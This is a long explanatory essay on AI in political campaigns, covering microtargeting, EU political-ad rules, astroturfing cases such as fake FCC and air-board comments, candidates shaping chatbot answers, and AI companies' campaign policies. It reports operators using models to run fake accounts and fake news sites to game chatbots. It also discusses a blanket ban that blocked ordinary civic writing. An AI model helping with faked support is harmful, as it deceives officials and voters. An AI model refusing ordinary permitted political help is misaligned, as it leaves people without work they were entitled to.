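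Tailored messages are also harder for opponents to check. If the Yes campaign puts a false figure on a billboard, the No campaign will see it and answer it, but it may never hear about the same figure in a text to 400 renters. This is a problem even when a campaign believes everything it sends, because honest people make mistakes and their opponents are the most eager to find them. A campaign can address this by publishing every version on its website, and an assistant that has just written twelve leaflets can put that page together in a minute.

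The people a campaign doesn't contact are easier to overlook. If a leaflet costs 50 cents and has a 1.6-point effect, gaining a vote costs about $35 among people with a 90 percent chance of voting and about $156 among people with a 20 percent chance. A campaign short of money will skip the unlikely voters, who then hear less about the election and have less reason to vote in the next one. Campaigns did this long before AI, but better predictions let them do it more thoroughly.

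Campaigns can also use targeting to discourage people from voting. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, reports on a study of undisclosed adverts that discouraged voting in the 2016 American presidential election and went mainly to particular demographic groups. People who saw them were less likely to vote than people who didn't. Since the advertisers chose their audience, some of that difference may have existed before the adverts ran. An assistant can refuse to write such adverts without knowing how well they work.

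But tailoring often serves the reader. A leaflet with all fourteen bus timetables would be fair, but few people would find it useful. Targeting also saves money. Mailing all 40,000 homes would cost the Yes campaign $20,000, while mailing the 6,000 nearest Route 4 would cost $3,000. In *Benefits of "Microtargeting"*, written for the Institute for Free Speech, an American advocacy group, Baiocco (2021) argues that cheap online targeting lets ordinary people reach an audience, and that a ban would favour wealthy speakers and the status quo. Simchon and colleagues instead expect targeting to favour organisations that can reach very large populations, because they have the most to gain from a small improvement per person. Both could be right, since a riders' group may need targeting to be heard at all, while a national party gains more votes from it.

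These arguments support different rules for different kinds of tailoring. The case for relevance and access is strongest for translations, local facts and practical interests, which need little personal data. It is weakest for tailoring to personality and insecurity, where the privacy objection is most serious and there is little evidence that it helps the campaign. An honest campaign would lose very little if an assistant declined only this last kind of request.

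### The European Union's limits on personal data

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) regulates the data behind political adverts and leaves their content alone. Most of it has applied since 10 October 2025. An advertiser may use personal data to target online political adverts, or to decide who sees them, only under three conditions:

- it collected the data from the person directly
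- the person gave explicit consent to this use for political advertising, separately from any other consent
- it does not profile people using especially sensitive data, such as political opinions or religious beliefs

The last condition holds even if the person agrees to the profiling. It also covers sensitive traits that software infers from ordinary data, even if the guess is wrong. Targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age is illegal too. Parties and non-profit groups may still write to their members, former members and subscribers, provided they don't use personal data to select among them.

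If the levy were on the ballot in an EU city, the Yes campaign could not buy a list of people who live alone and use it to target online adverts. It could ask people who sign up on its website for consent to use their postcodes this way. It could also translate its adverts, or write about Route 4, without anyone's consent, because neither needs personal data. These conditions cover only online advertising, not printed leaflets, though general data protection law still applies.

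Advertisers who target their adverts must also tell viewers which groups they aimed at, what kinds of data they used, how many people received the advert and whether AI helped to select them. Journalists, researchers and rival politicians can request this information for free, which partly answers the complaint that opponents can't see what they need to rebut. Disclosure probably does less to help the person reading the advert. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which political adverts matched to people's personalities kept their persuasive advantage even with pop-up warnings.

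The largest platforms left the market instead of complying. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cites "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty, and argues that the law means people will see less relevant content. Meta stopped carrying such adverts on 6 October 2025, and Google did so at about the same time. Politicians can still post on these platforms for free. Ingo Dachwitz, a journalist at the German site netzpolitik.org, calls the companies' exit a calculated move to avoid following the new rules. The title of his commentary, *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD* (2026), says that the ban helps the far-right party AfD.

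Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) puts more of the blame on the law. The group, which tracks political adverts, thinks the EU should have limited the law to transparency and checks on advertisers, and that the platforms would probably then have stayed. German parties and other political actors spent about €14 million on online adverts in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of that. The centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD each spent roughly five times as much as the AfD, and the Greens about ten times as much. Parties that had relied on adverts therefore lost more when the adverts disappeared.

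Who Targets Me concludes that this probably helped shape the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. Spending figures can't establish that, and the field experiments on digital adverts suggest that the lost adverts would have changed few votes. The figures also don't fit well with Baiocco's prediction that limits on targeting protect the status quo, since the established parties were the heavy buyers. However, national totals would not reveal a small local group that had depended on a few hundred euros of adverts.

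In *Wie Google und Meta die aktuellen Wahlkämpfe verändern*, Dachwitz (2026) found that campaigns in eastern Germany seemed to have become more varied after the exit, without paid online adverts. But they also depended more on the platforms' recommendation software, which Dachwitz says rewards populism.

The platforms have not fully enforced their own bans. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that politicians' adverts were still running in Ireland and that Meta rejects them once somebody points them out. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic enforcement failures on both political adverts and coordinated fake activity before Hungary's April 2026 election. Who Targets Me reports that a few hundred adverts got through in Saxony-Anhalt, but they reached few people and very few came from official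 campaigns.

The EU may still adjust the rules. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a meeting on 4 November 2026 to review early experience, clarify the law and make compliance easier. Meanwhile, campaigns in the EU have lost a channel that verified advertisers and showed who had paid. They rely more on unpaid posts, influencers and networks of supporters, where it is much harder to tell who is behind a message.

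## Fake grassroots support and hidden sponsors

Campaigns depend on unpaid supporters to post, write letters and talk to their neighbours, and getting them to do it takes a lot of organising. Organising becomes astroturfing when the campaign fakes the support or hides its own part in it, even if everything it says about the issue is true. The claim in a letter to the city council that a $90 tax would strain a pensioner's budget may be true, but the letter still misleads the council if no pensioner wrote it or agreed to send it.

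### What officials and voters learn from support

Astroturfing can misrepresent who is speaking, how many people agree, whether they reached their views independently, and who is paying. Officials and voters use all four facts as evidence.

When a hospital cleaner writes to a council member about late buses, the council member hears from someone who rides them and can write back with a question. If a campaign invented the cleaner, the letter describes a long wait that nobody experienced, and the council member has only the campaign's claim that the buses are late.

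Officials also use letters to estimate how many people care about an issue. If one in a hundred opponents of a tax writes, forty letters suggest about 4,000 opponents, a significant number in a city where 100,000 people will vote. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner explain that politicians have long taken the effort of writing as a strong sign that an issue matters to people. But when one person can use software to write forty letters in a minute, the letters may no longer show that many people oppose the tax.

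Ten letters about the same unlit stop contain ten independent observations if residents wrote them separately, but may contain only one if they are based on one campaign's draft, even if all ten signers agree with it. Voters reason in much the same way when they see a dozen neighbours praising the levy online.

Knowing who paid for a message helps people guess what it leaves out. If a bus manufacturer funds a riders' group, the group may still be right that the city needs new buses, but a voter would want to check its figures elsewhere.

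### From a ghostwriter to an invented resident

Writing words for other people to use is a normal part of politics. For several common practices, the table shows what is real and what can mislead.

| Practice | What is real | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten speech | A speaker who adopts the words and answers for them | Very little |
| Template letter | Signers who chose to send it | Independence, if the organiser stays hidden |
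| Template reworded by AI for each signer | Signers, if they approved the text | Independence, because the letters look unrelated |
| Paid canvassing | A campaign with a message | Motive, if the canvasser poses as a volunteer |
| Letter in a real person's name without consent | The name | The speaker, the number, independence and usually the payer |
| Letter in an invented voice | Nothing about the speaker | The speaker, the number, independence and usually the payer |

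A candidate who delivers a speech written by a consultant or an AI assistant takes responsibility for it, and the audience still knows it is hearing from one person. Likewise, a resident who asks an assistant to turn rough notes into a letter is responsible for the letter, and its readers still count one resident. *How AI Threatens Democracy* (Kreps and Kriner, 2023) says this kind of help could bolster civic engagement, but that the same technology threatens democratic representation when people use it at scale.

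Suppose a campaign writes a template letter to a council and 400 supporters sign it. All 400 are real people who chose to act, so the count is accurate, though clicking "send" shows weaker feeling than composing a letter. The identical wording helps council staff see that one organisation drafted the text. An assistant that rewrites the template in 400 styles removes that clue. The variety is real if supporters supply their own reasons and approve the results, but if the assistant only swaps phrases and adds anecdotes, the letters falsely appear to have 400 separate authors.

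Being paid doesn't weaken a canvasser's arguments, but people may assume that a canvasser at their door believes in the cause. California's legislature voted in 2026 to require paid signature gatherers to say that they are paid before they hand over a petition, according to the Assembly Committee on Elections' *Elections-Related Measures Approved by the Legislature in 2026* (2026). State law already requires a disclaimer when a campaign committee pays someone else to post for it online, and a bill described in Nakano's *Legislative Update* (2026) would let the authorities enforce this rule.

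Organising becomes fakery when a campaign speaks for people who haven't agreed. Since 1974, California has banned lobbyists from creating "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" for a proposed law or regulation, and from writing to state officials in the name of an invented person or of a real one without consent. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026) analyses a bill, since signed, that extends the ban to companies that employ lobbyists. The state regulator's records contain one enforcement action under these rules, a $2,000 fine in 2012 over a message from a coalition that did not exist. The rules don't cover lobbying of cities and counties, so they wouldn't apply to fake letters to a city council about a transit levy.

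### Fake comments and fake constituents

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received about 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reports that the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Contractors hired by the broadband industry, which wanted the repeal, submitted more than 8.5 million comments. The investigators concluded that nearly all of these were fake and used people's identities without their knowledge. A 19-year-old college student who wanted to keep the rules submitted another 7.7 million under names and addresses that his software made up. The investigators could not identify who sent 1.6 million more. A simple count of comments for and against the repeal would mostly have compared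 fake comments from the two sides.

Arbel reports that one contractor reused personal details from a data breach and that the firms involved paid $4.4 million in penalties. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) adds that the same firms had sent more than a million messages in other proceedings. The investigators found no direct evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, although the campaign's organisers had ignored clear warning signs. Law&Crime reports that the Attorney General did not find that the companies had broken New York law, so a client who orders millions of comments without asking about their source can apparently avoid most of the blame.

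Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, argue that the fraud came to light because it was relatively crude. But repeated wording is weak evidence of fraud, since lawful template letters produce it too. It shows that many comments have one author, and someone still has to check whether the people named on them agreed. Most of the 2017 fraud didn't need AI-written text, because the deception was in the names attached to the comments.

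Kreps and Kriner tested whether officials would notice machine-written text. In 2020 they had students write letters for the left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to write similar ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Legislators replied to the AI emails almost as often as to the students' emails, with an overall gap of two percentage points. The reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health policy, but the rate for AI emails was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

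A reply shows that the email passed whatever check the office made, but not that the legislator believed it, because some offices answer anything that resembles constituent mail. Some legislators noticed flaws, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father, or the lack of any detail about the district. Current models seldom make these mistakes, and they can look up local details such as the name of a school. Staff who still judge emails by style will miss the fakes and may dismiss real people who write blandly.

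### The dispute over California's gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, the consultant who used CiviClick for the campaign, didn't answer questions about who had paid for it. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

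The district's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five replied. Two had sent their emails, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. At that response rate, the staff would have to contact around 3,400 people to estimate the share to within ten percentage points. It would be easier to ask CiviClick for records of when and how each person agreed.

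CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign but confirms that it offers clients AI tools to personalise messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial and has asked prosecutors to investigate. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) quotes a state senator who says that regulators can do their jobs only if public comments reflect the views of real people. On that reasoning, consent matters more than AI. Whether a comment is real depends on whether the person named on it read it, agreed with it and chose to send it, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it.

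Some of the opposition was real. South Coast AQMD (2025) released a file of letters that includes a useful detail for the board: one resident of a mountain community relies on gas for heat when the electric company shuts off the power in high winds. About 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board to expect a legal challenge. Klink's claim that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference" appeared in a sponsored article, and consultants have an interest in claiming victories.

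Clevinger told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people. With 20,000 emails sent, at most about 4 percent of those people responded, and there was roughly one email for every 850 residents of the district. Even if every email was genuine, the board could have judged the response much better if the emails had included the line "CiviClick asked 500,000 people to write to you".

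Takemura reports that ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area denied sending comments that another campaign had submitted in their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen comments for AI.

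### One letter or a thousand

An assistant has no reason to be suspicious when a resident asks for a letter opposing a city levy. The person who signs the letter presumably holds the opinion in it. Even if the user is lying about living in the city, the council gets only one misleading letter. A request for a thousand letters from a thousand residents is different because the user can't hold all the opinions the letters express. An organiser with a thousand real supporters can ask them for their reasons and doesn't need an assistant to invent their jobs, streets and grievances.

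On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law that makes a similar distinction (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). The law bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency. Its changes to open-meeting and public-records law don't stop people from using AI to take part themselves, as long as the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person", though the law doesn't set a numerical limit.

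The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) records objections to an earlier draft. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, pointed out that campaigners lawfully submit thousands of comments and that Californians may speak at local public meetings under an alias. Officials who wanted to know which comments came from humans would probably have to invade the commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone to be an AI and then ignore them. These are good reasons to keep officials from guessing who is human, but they are weaker objections to the ban on invented participants, which the committee proposed adding in response to such concerns. Because that ban covers only AI, it would probably have missed most of the fake comments of 2017, and other laws against fraud would have to cover those.

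An astroturfer can also ask for one letter at a time, as a resident would. If 2,000 real residents want help with a letter and one operator makes 40 separate requests, an assistant that refused them all would turn away 50 residents for each fake letter it stopped. A better policy is to help with single letters and watch the conversation for signs of astroturfing, such as a list of characters to write as, a request to vary the style to hide a common author, or an instruction not to mention the organiser.

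When the No campaign asks for forty letters in forty voices, the assistant can refuse but still help. It can write one strong letter for the campaign to sign, or a page of facts for supporters to draw on. It can also design a short form that asks supporters what the tax would mean for them, then draft a letter from each answer for the supporter to correct and send. This might produce only 25 letters, but the council would learn from them how the tax would affect the people who sent them.

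Catching the operator who makes 40 separate requests is a job for the AI company's investigators. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on influence operations they have found among their users. Operators have mostly used the models for routine work, such as drafting comments, translating posts and writing biographies for fake profiles. Some have gone further and had a model decide when their accounts should like or share something. Most of the operations in these reports seem to have reached few real people. That is only partly reassuring, because a company can report only what it detects, and the better operators may be harder to detect or may use downloaded models.

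### What chatbots say about candidates

Campaigns have begun to write for chatbots as well as for voters. About a quarter of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, according to the head of a civic group quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*. Chatbots now search the web before they answer questions about current events, so a new page can change an answer quickly. The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) reports an experiment by the research firm Caucus AI in which new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes.

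Dustin Lloyd, a candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had little information about him. One recommended his opponent because of her focus on small businesses, which was also his main subject. He published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, and its answers then favoured him. This is one candidate's experience, and chatbots can answer the same question differently from day to day, so the new page may not explain all of the change. But Lloyd's approach was fair, because his name was on the page and a voter who followed the link would know whose view it was.

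Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes another candidate, a man near Denver who was running for the board of a regional transit district. Chatbots sometimes said this office did not exist. He arranged profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race.

A harder case is the strategy document that the firm Visigent wrote for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger for governor of Massachusetts. It proposed hundreds of policy pages designed for chatbots, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and content on the discussion site Reddit. The firm would track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The document is a sales pitch and doesn't show what his campaign did. The policy pages would be acceptable if they were accurate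 and carried the campaign's name. Paid placements would be hidden sponsorship unless the website labeled them as advertising. A Reddit post would be fair if its author disclosed working for the campaign, since readers there expect to hear from ordinary users.

Networks of sites that pose as independent are plainly deceptive. Suppose the Yes campaign sets up five neighbourhood news sites, and all five report that the levy will cut traffic by a fifth. A chatbot that finds the figure in five places may treat it as well supported, much as five letters might impress a council member. The voter is worse off than the council member, because the chatbot may show one confident sentence in place of the five pages. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* specifically bans this practice, along with older kinds of astroturfing. An assistant can help the campaign write one good page about traffic, with its source and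 the campaign's name at the top, and decline to write the other four.

### What disclosure can repair

Disclosure works best when the campaign has real supporters and has hidden only its own role. A template letter that ends "No on the Levy drafted this letter, and I chose to send it" gives the council nearly all the information it needs. A paid canvasser can disclose the payment in one short sentence. The sponsor's name also has to show who is funding the campaign. "Paid for by Neighbours for Better Streets" is accurate but useless if one construction company supplied all the money. California's requirement that campaign adverts name their top contributors helps with this.

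Labeling a letter sent in a real person's name without their consent doesn't fix it, because the person still hasn't agreed to it. A letter from an invented resident is no longer deceptive if it says the resident is fictional, but then the council has no reason to count it. Most of the consultants in the AAPC survey objected even to invented letters that were labeled as fictional.

Campaigns and officials can also focus disclosure on the wrong fact. If a council asked people to label letters written with AI, a resident with poor English who had used an assistant would have to add the label, but a contractor who pasted a form letter under 10,000 stolen names would not. Staff who discounted labelled letters would be discounting real people. The council would do better to ask whether the person named chose to send the letter, and whether an organisation drafted or paid for it.

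Labels also get lost when people or chatbots summarize a message. A clerk who reports "312 letters against" leaves out every footnote, and a chatbot may omit a sponsor's name that appears only in small print at the bottom of a page. The assistant can make this less likely by naming the source in the same sentence as the claim. "The Yes campaign estimates that the levy will cut traffic by a fifth" is more likely to keep its source when copied than a bare claim with a disclaimer underneath.

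Some people have good reasons not to give their names. A bus driver who thinks the transit agency wastes money may fear losing their job for saying so, and an assistant can help them write a letter to the council signed "a transit employee". That signature leaves out the driver's name but describes the author accurately, though it would be false on a letter from the No campaign itself.

Even if all the letters were genuine and properly labelled, the council couldn't use them to measure opinion, because people who write letters differ from people who don't. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on polls of their districts and on town meetings. The council would learn far more about support for the levy from a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents than from 20,000 emails. Letters are more useful for learning about things a poll doesn't cover, such as the unlit stop.

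## The rules AI companies have written

OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid an organiser from inventing forty residents and writing to the council in their names, but they disagree about honest campaigning. An AI company can refuse to help with campaigns, help but limit how many people a message reaches and how narrowly the campaign targets it, or ban only deception. Anthropic banned campaigning in 2024 and had moved to rules against deception by November 2026, while OpenAI still restricts scale and targeting.

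### How Anthropic's rules changed

In June 2024, Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to lobby or to promote any candidate, party, issue or position. Read literally, the rules prohibited a resident from using Claude to help write a letter asking the council to light a bus stop. According to Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), the company enforced these rules by modifying prompts on its website, auditing what business customers built and, in extreme cases, suspending accounts.

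Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) says the company imposed the ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes, and that it still took this risk seriously. It was ending the ban because users had complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, the policy instead prohibited uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters. The Yes volunteer could now have Claude write a leaflet but not rank the people in the voter file.

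Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, so the 2025 rules applied during those campaigns. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already prohibited this, but it moved the relevant rules from separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation into a single section on deceptive campaigns, which covers both political and commercial activity.

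In that section, Anthropic bans customers from faking support, hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence the public or officials, and building or selling tools for such deception. A separate section on elections covers four main abuses of political messaging:

- automated calls or messages to voters or officials, sent at scale, that hide their artificial origin
- content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, campaign or election authority
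- false or misleading claims about candidates, parties, policies or voting
- attempts to keep people from voting through deception or intimidation

Neither section bans targeting voters. Rijo (2026) likewise reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

Other parts of the policy still limit targeting indirectly. Customers may not break privacy laws, use biometric data to infer people's political opinions, or exploit people because of their age, disability or circumstances. An appeal that used guilt to solicit very frequent donors over 80 would probably break the last rule. The policy forbids illegal activity in general, so a campaign that ignored the EU's consent rules for targeted adverts would also violate Anthropic's terms.

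The Yes campaign's mailing list of people who live alone and worry about crime is harder to classify if the leaflet sent only to them is accurate and names its sponsor. Anthropic bans products that use manipulative techniques to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions, but it doesn't define "manipulative", and the philosophers' definitions lead to different conclusions about this list.

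Violations seem to be rare on Anthropic's consumer app. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51 percent of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002 percent of conversations broke the company's election rules. That is roughly one violation for every 250 conversations about elections. But campaign software usually connects to a model through a developer's account, not the consumer app, so this sample would miss a texting bot. One violation can also matter a great deal if the user sends the result to 50,000 people.

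### OpenAI's limits on scale

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use its models for internal memos, research, data analysis and administration. They may also use the models for help with a speech, script or talking points that a person will deliver. Campaigns may not use them to create emails, texts, posts or adverts for distribution, decide which voters should get which message, run public chatbots, or connect their messages to software that sends them.

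OpenAI doesn't allow segmented messaging, even if a person checks each message. Its restrictions apply to everyone, so the Yes volunteer can't avoid them by using a personal account. Some consultants are probably breaking them already, given how many in the AAPC survey used ChatGPT and how many used AI to help write campaign copy.

OpenAI also relies on these restrictions to replace an earlier safeguard. In April 2025 it announced that it would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, Fortune (2025) reported. Instead, it would restrict the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor for violations. This change makes the restrictions harder to relax, because OpenAI would first need another way to judge how much harm a more persuasive model could do.

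### The Model Spec's rule on political targeting

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. This is a "root" rule, so neither users nor companies that build on the model can switch it off. The *Model Spec* allows persuasive political content for a broad audience, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

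The rule's examples cover more than the word "manipulate" suggests. One forbidden request is for a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Such a letter could be honest, openly sponsored and full of good reasons. Another is for ways to turn India's more than 900 million voters against their government. In practice, the rule restricts political targeting whether or not the message is manipulative by any of the philosophers' accounts.

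OpenAI applies the rule even when users ask the model to persuade them. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters wants to test his support for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model should offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests, but no argument tailored to him. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could get a targeted message by pretending to be the target. The loophole is real, but closing it makes the model less useful to people who sincerely want their views challenged. The recommended answer also mentions topics that might interest him as a parent, which shows how hard it is to separate relevant information from tailored persuasion.

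Users can also get round the rule through an exception for text they supply themselves. OpenAI classes the material this rule covers as "restricted content", which the model may translate, paraphrase or correct for grammar as long as it adds nothing new of that kind. A volunteer who writes a rough letter aimed at anxious pensioners could therefore ask for a cleaner version, though sending it out at scale would still break the usage policy. The exception makes sense for translation, since the user already has the text, but less sense for polishing a letter, because a clumsy draft may be much less persuasive than the finished version.

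OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI describes reorganising it around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, and that the model can take a side when asked. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

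OpenAI did not change the Spec's "red lines", which it applies to every use of its models. One of them rules out targeted or large-scale manipulation and eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI has therefore probably not abandoned its limits on political targeting, although it may have reworded the specific rule.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. Some of the older political examples have the same problem. A request to play on a neighbour's insecurities is easy to refuse, but an assistant needs more guidance on a leaflet for renters near Route 4, which names a particular group, tells them something useful and exploits nobody. The Spec's general wording might permit the leaflet, but the example of the letter to Black men suggests it isn't allowed.

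### What OpenAI learned from a public survey

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked four possible replies to each sample request and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. According to a later OpenAI post, the requests covered several rules, including the one on political manipulation. Disagreements clustered around limits on speech, including political content.

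OpenAI adopted some of the changes that participants' answers suggested but was cautious about loosening its limits. It worried that more permissive rules might enable mass manipulation and that a model couldn't reliably tell what a user intended. It also pointed out that participants had judged individual replies and may not have considered what would happen if campaigns used the same help to target huge numbers of people. OpenAI kept the rule in the version of the Spec it published two months later.

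The point about scale is good. Someone who reads one letter tailored to a nurse may reasonably find it more helpful than a generic letter, but learns nothing from it about the effect of a million such letters. Still, the survey can't show that people would support the restriction if they thought about scale, because nobody asked them. OpenAI could test this by showing two groups the same replies and telling only one that a campaign would send similar messages to every voter in the country.

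### Google and Meta

Google and Meta also have rules that focus on deception. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans deceptive impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, but has no general ban on campaigning. The policy for Llama 4, a model that Meta released in 2025 for anyone to download, bans disinformation, impersonation and fake online engagement. If a campaign runs the model on its own computer, Meta is unlikely to notice a violation unless somebody reports it.

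### Eight requests about the levy

The table shows how Anthropic's 2024 ban, OpenAI's current restrictions and Anthropic's current policy would apply to the transit levy. These are interpretations of the rules, and a company's staff might decide some cases differently.

| Request | Anthropic in 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the transit agency's budget for campaign staff | Probably | Yes | Yes |
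| Write a speech for the No campaign's rally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help a resident write to the council about the levy | No | Probably | Yes |
| Write a leaflet for 12,000 homes | No | No | Yes, if it isn't misleading |
| Rank a voter file by who should get which message | No | No | Yes, if the use of the data is lawful |
| Write a text that plays on the fears of people who live alone | No | No | Unclear |
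| Run a texting bot that argues for the levy | No | No | Yes, if it discloses that it is AI |
| Write forty letters from invented residents | No | No | No |

OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree about the leaflet, the voter file and the bot. Anthropic's September 2025 rules would also have barred Claude customers from ranking the voter file.

OpenAI would probably allow the resident's letter, but its usage policy bans lobbying, and a letter to a council is lobbying in the ordinary sense. In explaining the policy, OpenAI focuses on messages produced at scale and allows advocates to get help with their own remarks. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would allow a Spanish version of the leaflet. It permits work on accessibility but prohibits workflows that adapt messages for mass distribution, and translating a campaign leaflet could be either.

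The Spec allows ChatGPT to write the leaflet for a general audience, but the Yes volunteer breaks the usage policy by mailing it to 12,000 homes. An assistant could prevent some accidental violations by mentioning the restriction when the user describes the mailing.

### Choosing where to draw the line

A complete ban on campaigning is the easiest rule to apply evenly. A grader who must reject every campaign leaflet doesn't have to decide whether "25 cents a day" is misleading, and the company can't favour a party by accepting its claims more readily than the other side's. However, somebody still has to decide what counts as campaigning, and under Anthropic's 2024 wording it could include advocacy for longer library hours. The ban also prevents the assistant from giving help most people would consider harmless, such as tidying a candidate's speech.

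OpenAI's restrictions avoid some of that drawback because they don't restrict the speech itself. The company says that limiting campaign uses gives the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The changes they face include letters that councils can't easily trace to real people and bots that answer voters' texts. A mistake about scale is also hard to undo once campaigns have built their operations around the technology.

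But OpenAI gives no date or test for deciding when society has had enough time. Delay also helps less when campaigns can switch to Claude or download a model, though it still helps some because not everyone will switch. OpenAI could strengthen the argument by naming what it is waiting for, such as a field trial of texting bots or a reliable way for officials to check that constituents are real.

A consultant could fairly complain that the present limits are arbitrary. Suppose the Yes campaign asks ChatGPT for a 100-word appeal. OpenAI allows this if 200 volunteers will read the appeal over the phone, because it is then a script for people to deliver, but prohibits it if the campaign will send the same words by text. The volunteers might reach just as many voters, and a phone call may well be more persuasive than a text.

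There are reasons for the distinction, though. A volunteer who reads a script can notice that a figure is wrong, answer a question or refuse to continue. Volunteers' limited hours also restrict how many different scripts a campaign can use. Any numerical limit would also be arbitrary near its edge, as a speed limit is. A model can apply a simple rule more predictably than it can judge each campaign. The complaint is strongest when a person has reviewed every word of a single leaflet, because the leaflet then has most of the advantages of a volunteer reading a script, and OpenAI still prohibits it.

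Small campaigns probably lose most from such a rule. If a freelance writer charges $600 for a leaflet, the Yes campaign would spend a tenth of the $6,000 it has for printing and postage. A national party already employs writers, so the rule would add little to its costs. The permitted uses, such as analysing polls and planning operations, also do more for a campaign that has polls and operations than for a first-time candidate working alone. But if OpenAI allowed unlimited texting bots, a party with millions of phone numbers would gain more than a riders' group. A company worried about fairness could permit a few reviewed leaflets while keeping the ban on bots.

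Anthropic's current approach interferes least with honest political speech. A riders' group and the homeowners can each make their case to the whole city, and voters can judge between them. The rules also match the harm more closely, because a nurse invented by the Yes campaign deceives voters whether she appears in a speech to thirty people or a text to 30,000.

The drawback of banning deception is that someone has to judge what is deceptive. Anthropic bans misleading claims about policies, and politicians often accuse each other of making them. A grader with political leanings could enforce the ban more strictly against one side. Claude also doesn't have all the information it would need to judge. A volunteer who says that a riders' group is paying for a leaflet may be hiding a bus manufacturer's donation, and neither Claude nor the leaflet's readers could tell.

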